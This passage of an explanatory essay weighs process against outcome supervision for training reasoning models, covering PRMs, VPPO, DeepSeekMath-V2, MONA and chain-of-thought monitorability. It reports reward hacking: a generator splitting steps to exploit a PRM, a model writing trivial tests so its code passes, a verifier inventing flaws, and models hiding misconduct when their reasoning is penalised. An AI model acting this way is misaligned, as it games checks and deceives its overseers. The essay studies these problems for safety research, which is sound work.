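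DeepSeek gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation. The third reason applies equally to ORMs, and DeepSeek avoided those for reasoning tasks too. R1's success therefore shows how well RL can work when an answer key replaces the learned verifier, not that ORMs are better than PRMs.

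The company reports no accuracy figures for its PRM experiments and says their failure does not rule out the approach. It gives some evidence that reward hacking was a practical problem. When training the final R1 model for general helpfulness, it used learned reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Schulman had not treated step-by-step feedback as essential either. In May 2024 he told Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that he expected "any kind of training at carrying out these long projects" to make models much better, whether the supervision covered the final output or each step. He was talking about work such as whole coding projects, and did not say which kind of supervision would work better.

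### Can final rewards stand in for step rewards?

The theorem that Jia and colleagues proved seems to support DeepSeek's choice, since it shows that total rewards can be enough to recover useful rewards for each step. It rests on four assumptions:

- A fixed policy produced all the recorded attempts before learning began.
- The total reward for an attempt is the sum of the rewards for its steps.
- The true reward function is among the candidates that the method considers.
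- The recorded attempts cover the steps that the new policy would take.

To see why coverage is hard to guarantee for language models, write d^π(s, a) for the probability that the new policy π reaches position s and takes step a there, and d^data(s, a) for the same probability under the policy that produced the records. The constant C in the error bound is the largest ratio between them:

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

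In a board game, many sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so C may be small even if the records contain few complete games like the ones the new policy would play. In a written solution, the position is normally all the text so far, which can be reached in only one way. C then depends on how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to write a whole solution. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of 20 correct steps, C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of coverage loses its advantage when each token counts as a step. They also leave open whether a similar result holds for RL on newly generated attempts, which is how DeepSeek trained R1.

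The same paper also finds that automatic step labels can encourage the wrong behaviour when the reward for each step is the chance of success from the position it leads to. A solution whose first nine steps each lead to a position with a 0.8 chance of success receives a total reward of 7.2 even if it then ends in a wrong answer, while a correct three-step solution with chances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 receives only 2.7.

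Rewarding the change in value avoids this. If R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the changes over a solution of T steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\right] = R - V(s_1)$$

and V(s₁) is the same for every solution to a given problem, so the best way to earn reward is still to get the answer right. Jia and colleagues proved a general version of this. They also constructed a case where rewarding the values themselves produces a policy that falls at least a third of the maximum reward short of the best one. They mention *Math-Shepherd* as an example of a method that relies on such values. Its accuracy gains show that the danger does not always materialise.

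### Using the PRM only to find the first mistake

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the answer key and used the PRM only to locate the first mistake in solutions with wrong answers. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), gives a partial reward to the steps before that mistake.

Suppose the generator writes four solutions of equal length, of which one is correct and three go wrong a third of the way through. With final-answer rewards alone, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves every token of the failed solutions with −0.25, including those in the correct opening steps. VPPO gives the tokens in those steps a reward of 0.5. If it rewards the whole opening third, the average over the four solutions becomes 0.375, so the opening steps get +0.125 and the rest of each failed solution gets −0.375. Unlike GRPO with final-answer rewards,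 VPPO also provides a training signal when all the solutions are wrong.

The PRM was the filtered 7-billion-parameter model from Zhang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues treated the first step it scored below 0.8 as the first mistake. They compared VPPO with three other methods on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Generator | GRPO, final answers only | Final answers mixed with average PRM score | Extra reward for share of correct steps | VPPO |
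|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

Compared with training on final answers alone, mixing in the PRM's raw scores made all three generators worse, while VPPO improved all three by 1.4 to 1.9 points. This suggests that a PRM can be accurate enough to locate a mistake even if its scores are not a good training target. VPPO's gains are modest, though, and uneven across benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter generator, more than two thirds of the average improvement comes from one competition, HMMT February 2025, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%.

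The generator could exploit even this limited use of a PRM. When Liu and colleagues rewarded everything before the first mistake, the generator learnt to split its work into many tiny steps, which moved more text into the rewarded part. They reduced the problem by not rewarding the last stretch before the mistake. The method still relies on the generator numbering its steps, so it only partly answers DeepSeek's objection that steps are hard to define.

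The group also offers evidence that failed solutions are worth saving. Of 3,000 sampled failures, 88% began with at least one correct step. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the generator failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. The comparison favors continuing from these openings, because the generator had 32 tries from each one, or up to 1,024 per problem.

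Their theoretical result, unlike Jia and colleagues', favors step rewards. For a simplified tree of reasoning steps with H levels and few correct paths, they proved that learning from final answers takes at least on the order of 2^H/H attempts, while learning from their step rewards takes at most on the order of H, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 levels, that is roughly 52,000 attempts against 20. The two theorems are compatible because in a tree, as in text, only one path leads to each position, so Jia and colleagues' C can itself be as large as 2^H. A model can learn a great deal from final answers once it sometimes succeeds, but on a hard problem it may take a very long time to succeed at all.

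### Proofs, where there is no answer to check

An answer key is little help when the task is to prove a theorem, because the statement to prove is already known and all that matters is whether the reasoning is sound. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) reported that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. DeepSeek therefore returned to a learned verifier, less than a year after rejecting learned verifiers for R1's reasoning training.

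This verifier writes an analysis listing any problems it finds in a proof, then scores the whole proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Because it does not score each step, it is not a PRM in the 2023 sense. Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and RL rewarded the verifier for matching their scores.

The verifier could earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the problems that justified the score. Shao and colleagues added a "meta-verifier", trained on expert ratings of the verifier's analyses, to check that the problems were real and justified the score. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

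The generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the quality of the assessment for 24%. A fundamentally flawed proof therefore gets a reward of 0.24 if the assessment gives it 0 and correctly explains why, but nothing if the assessment gives it 1. The generator gets the highest reward by finding and fixing the problems before it finishes.

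To keep the verifier from falling behind the generator, the group retrained it on the generator's new proofs. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any problems it reported. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced all human labels. PRIME, an earlier method, also updates its verifier during RL. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, PRIME combines final-answer rewards with step rewards that need no step labels. In a December 2025 interview with Cursor, a maker of coding software, Schulman discussed training generators and verifiers together and why value functions are currently unpopular in RL. The summary on daily.dev lists these topics but not his arguments.

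DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the proofs, so the results do not rely on the verifier's scores. The system needed a great deal of computation at test time to achieve them. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

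These results show that a learned verifier can guide RL without reward hacking ruining the training, at least when developers check the verifier's criticisms and keep retraining it. They are weaker evidence for grading every step, because the experiments do not compare this verifier with a PRM. Each of its training labels judges the reasoning in a whole proof, rather than a single step or a final answer.

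## Does process supervision make models safer?

In their 2023 paper, Lightman and colleagues argued for process supervision on grounds of safety as well as accuracy. They expected it to produce reasoning that people can follow, because it encourages models to use methods that people endorse. They called it "inherently safer" because it rewards good reasoning directly instead of treating good outcomes as a sign of good behaviour. They also said it had a negative alignment tax, meaning that choosing the safer training method improves performance instead of reducing it.

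The experiments only measured how well verifiers chose among solutions from a fixed generator, so the results cannot show whether a PRM would make a model reason more clearly or behave better. When OpenAI announced the work, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their research, made much the same objection. The commenter found some of the arguments compelling but said that the experiments were about capabilities and were connected to safety only by analogy.

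The analogy depends on false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues describe these as a kind of misaligned behaviour, which process supervision discourages. It is a mild kind, since a faulty solution to an algebra problem isn't deliberate deception.

### Can people follow the reasoning?

In the 2023 experiments, the ORM and the PRM chose among solutions from the same generator, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of supervision makes reasoning easier to read. Testing that would require training two copies of a generator, one with each kind of supervision, and comparing their solutions.

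Uesato and colleagues came closer in 2022 because they trained generators. They took one trained on human-written solutions and trained it further with RL on final answers. It then made fewer mistakes in its answers and slightly more in its reasoning, though the latter increase was not statistically significant. Even a clear increase would have been weak evidence about readability, since a wrong step can be easy to read.

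Developers have since trained many reasoning models largely on outcomes, and the models' chains of thought provide another check. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a model's misbehaviour from its chain of thought. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only the model's actions and final answers. Over two of OpenAI's large RL runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little.

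OpenAI acknowledges that two runs cannot rule out a decline with much more RL. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn of such a decline in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, because a reward for correct answers gives a model no particular reason to keep its reasoning readable. They cite earlier experiments in which language models trained this way drifted away from legible English. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quoted a passage by an OpenAI model that was already written in clipped fragments. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the paper's senior authors, replied that pressure to keep reasoning short could explain the bad grammar.

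So far, outcome-based training has harmed readability less than supporters of process supervision feared. Process supervision might still do better, but the 2023 experiments add no evidence for that to the original argument.

### The origin of "inherently safer"

For this claim, Lightman and colleagues cite a 2022 essay, *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought. Stuhlmüller and Byun give most of the credit for its ideas to Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, first author on DeepMind's 2022 paper.

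Stuhlmüller and Byun distinguish between trusting a result because the same method has succeeded many times before and trusting it because you understand why each part of the method should work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold properly, although nobody had launched one before, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. People would trust a process-based AI system in the same way. It would split a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, and people would supervise each of those.

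Stuhlmüller and Byun see outcome-based training as dangerous because people can't write down everything they want, so they reward a proxy that doesn't fully distinguish good outcomes from ones that only look good. A weak system may be unable to exploit the difference, but a powerful one might find it easier to tamper with the sensors or corrupt the institutions that measure its success than to succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe process supervision as "safety by construction" because a system trained without outcome measures has none to game.

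The 2023 method has only some of the features that this argument needs. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted a system whose components each have a known role, with as little uninterpretable computation as possible. Lightman and colleagues used one large network to write the whole solution, and their labellers could check the text but not the computation that produced it. Outcomes also influenced the labelling, since the labellers saw the correct answer and the group selected most of the solutions for labelling because their final answers were wrong. This does little harm in mathematics, where people want a correct answer, but it would do more harm in a task with a misleading measure of success.

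A PRM is also a proxy, because it is a model's estimate of what a human marker would say. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the generator learnt to split its work into tiny steps, which exploited a reward that depended on a PRM. Process supervision changes what a model can gain by cheating, but the model can still exploit a learned verifier.

### Testing the idea with MONA

Uesato and colleagues gave a more precise version of the argument in 2022. Suppose a system makes recommendations and is rewarded for how satisfied the user is at the end. It can get more reward by making the user's tastes easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each recommendation on its merits, a later change in taste adds nothing to the reward for the recommendation that caused it. The system could still change people's tastes, but training would not push it to do so.

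Google DeepMind tested a method based on this idea in 2025. The method is called MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary RL strengthens the action at step t according to all the reward that follows. With r for the reward at each step of a task with T steps, and leaving aside any discount for delay, that is

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval a_t of the step:

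$$M_t = r_t + a_t$$

The optimisation is myopic because the step gets no credit for what actually happens later, but the overseer can consider where the step is likely to lead, which makes the approval non-myopic.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes. The program passes 40% of the time with thorough tests and 95% with trivial ones. Under ordinary RL, the model learns to write trivial tests, since this raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.95. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is the overseer's rating of them. If the overseer rates thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, the model learns to write thorough tests, regardless of how often the program then fails. The figures are invented, but DeepMind's experiments included a task of this type. The model trained with ordinary RL learnt to exploit the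 reward over several steps, and MONA largely prevented this.

In the LessWrong discussion, Shah, who worked on MONA, called it "the most direct experimental paper on the safety idea behind process-based RL". It is more direct than the 2023 paper because MONA trained models and checked whether they learnt to misbehave. It also shows that scoring every step is not enough. In ordinary RL with a PRM, the reward for an early step can include the scores of later ones, so a model can still gain from an early step that makes it easier for later steps to score well. MONA protects against this by excluding later scores from the reward for each step.

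MONA could make a model less capable, because an overseer who doesn't see the point of a good but unusual step will discourage it. It also doesn't prevent the model from fooling the overseer with a trick that fits within a single step.

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examined a related proposal by the writer Holden Karnofsky, who had cited Stuhlmüller and Byun. Byrnes later added that the idea was now also called MONA. He concluded that the proposal depended partly on isolating the AI from the outside world while it is thinking, and that Karnofsky did not intend it as a complete solution. The 2023 method of marking the steps of a maths solution involves no such isolation, so support for Karnofsky's proposal does not automatically carry over to it.

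### How negative was the alignment tax?

In the main experiment, the PRM's accuracy was 5.8 percentage points higher than the ORM's. This is a negative alignment tax only if the PRM is also safer, which Lightman and colleagues argued but did not measure. The 5.8-point figure also leaves out the cost of the human labels, which is another reason a company might not adopt the method.

OpenAI's announcement says that the alignment tax is negative "at least in the math domain". The paper states the claim without that limit, but soon adds that nobody knows how far the results apply outside mathematics. Both say that a negative tax could lead more developers to adopt process supervision, since they are under pressure to release their most capable model.

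Later results in mathematics were less favourable. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, mixing a PRM's scores into the reward lowered accuracy, a positive tax, while using the PRM only to find the first mistake raised accuracy. Whether the tax is positive or negative therefore depends on how the developer uses the verifier and what the alternative is. In 2023 the alternative was an ORM, but DeepSeek's R1 later did well with no learned verifier for its reasoning.

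Stuhlmüller and Byun anticipated this in their essay for Ought. They conceded that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single measure of performance, and that systems trained this way had already outperformed structured systems for vision and language. They hoped that process-based systems might survive by rejecting changes that made them harder to understand. A commenter doubted that anyone would build a system with such a rule, because its maintainers would face strong pressure to optimise for results.

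### Was there ever a consensus?

Anthropic, which makes Claude, supported process supervision in 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, it said that limiting training to "process-oriented learning" might be the simplest way to reduce many of the problems with advanced AI. People would have to understand each step to approve it, and could give negative feedback to steps that involved deception or gathering resources. Anthropic described these as benefits "at least on a conceptual level" and said it also wanted to find the method's limitations.

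In July 2025 Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the 2021 paper on verifiers, quoted this passage in the LessWrong discussion, along with similar ones from DeepMind's 2022 paper and OpenAI's 2023 paper. He said that a couple of years earlier the safety community had agreed that process-based RL should come before outcome-based RL. He gave three reasons why the view had gone out of fashion:

- Outcome-based RL seemed to work better, so there was little point in recommending a method that could not compete.
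- It had not yet produced the opaque reasoning that people had worried about.
- It led to plenty of reward hacking, but this was fairly easy to see in the chain of thought as long as developers did not train against it.

Hilton concluded that developers will probably break a safety rule if it hinders the development of more capable models and breaking it causes no serious immediate danger. He expected this to happen to a rule against training on the chain of thought.

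Shah disputed the history. He recalled that many people at OpenAI had favoured outcome-based RL for safety reasons, because it put no pressure on the chain of thought. He thought perhaps 5 to 10 of the thousands of people at Google DeepMind had been keen on process-based RL for its safety. He said the claim might at best be true of Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, remembered it the same way. He said some safety researchers had tried to resist, but most had not.

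Hilton's quotations show that people at three leading companies had published the argument, but not how many of their colleagues agreed with it. Shah and Kokotajlo's accounts are better evidence of that, though they rely on memory. If Shah is right about OpenAI, the 2023 paper expressed one side of a disagreement within the company.

Shah and Hilton agreed more about what to do next. Shah roughly agreed with Hilton's lessons, and said he had never objected to rewarding outcomes on short tasks with answers that a program can check. He still favoured process-based RL for long tasks where success is hard to define. The 2023 experiments used mathematics problems with an answer key, which are almost the opposite of such tasks.

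### Marking a solution and penalising thoughts

The people at OpenAI whom Shah described were worried about a problem that hardly arose in the 2023 experiments, because the generator's chain of thought was also the answer that a reader would see and check. A reasoning model usually writes a long chain of thought and then a separate answer, so a developer can train on either.

If a person marks the steps of a finished proof and every step is valid, the proof is sound, whatever the model wrote while looking for it. A chain of thought is useful for a different reason, because it is evidence of what the model is trying to do. If a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, the model may cheat less, or it may only mention cheating less. Google found in a small training run that direct training pressure on a model's reasoning made the model less open about misconduct,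 according to its Gemini 4 Argon Safety Card, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong (Cheng, 2026).

Rewarding valid steps within a reasoning model's chain of thought falls between these cases. The reward changes the text that a monitor would read, even though the developer is not trying to suppress anything. Korbak and colleagues cite the papers by Uesato's and Lightman's groups as examples of process supervision and warn that shaping a chain of thought, even to make it shorter or its steps valid, might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

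They say process supervision could also make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. If it greatly improved a model's alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly, developers might reasonably accept the loss. They warn that a firm commitment to leave chains of thought alone could rule out useful safety methods.

### Schulman's endorsement and his own remarks

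Schulman, Samuel Bowman, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever are the four "expert endorsers" of the monitorability paper. Sutskever also co-wrote the 2023 paper, as did Bowen Baker, a senior author of the monitorability paper.

Schulman's endorsement of the 2025 paper does not retract the 2023 claim that rewarding approved steps is safer than rewarding outcomes. The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when they train and release models. Someone can support all of that and still think that process supervision is the safer way to train, a possibility the paper leaves open. Schulman also did not write the paper, and his endorsement doesn't show that he agrees with every sentence.

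The two papers are still in some tension. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues counted it as an advantage that process supervision "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought". If such a reward can also make the chain of thought less faithful, the method is not safer in every case, and "inherently" is too strong. Schulman co-authored a study of faithfulness, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Korbak and colleagues cite among their evidence that a chain of thought is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning.

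Schulman's own remarks on the safety of training are more tentative than either paper. In May 2024 he told Patel that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to write responses that people approve of, "does feel very safe". He said the model is only trying to produce a message that pleases someone and has no concern with anything else in the world. He thought a model that had to carry out a long series of actions with tools might be different, because it could have an incentive to do "wacky things that wouldn't make sense to a human" on the way to its final result.

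He immediately qualified this, saying that such a model would not necessarily have an incentive to do anything except produce a very good result. He found it hard to imagine why a model would try to take over the world before coding an app, but he thought an assignment such as "make money" might lead to worse behaviour.

This is close to the worry behind process supervision. Someone who approves a short message has seen nearly everything the model did, but may see very little of its work when approving the result of a long project. Schulman suggested running many tests for misbehaviour during training and having "something watching over the deployed AIs" for signs of trouble, but he did not go on to recommend marking each step.
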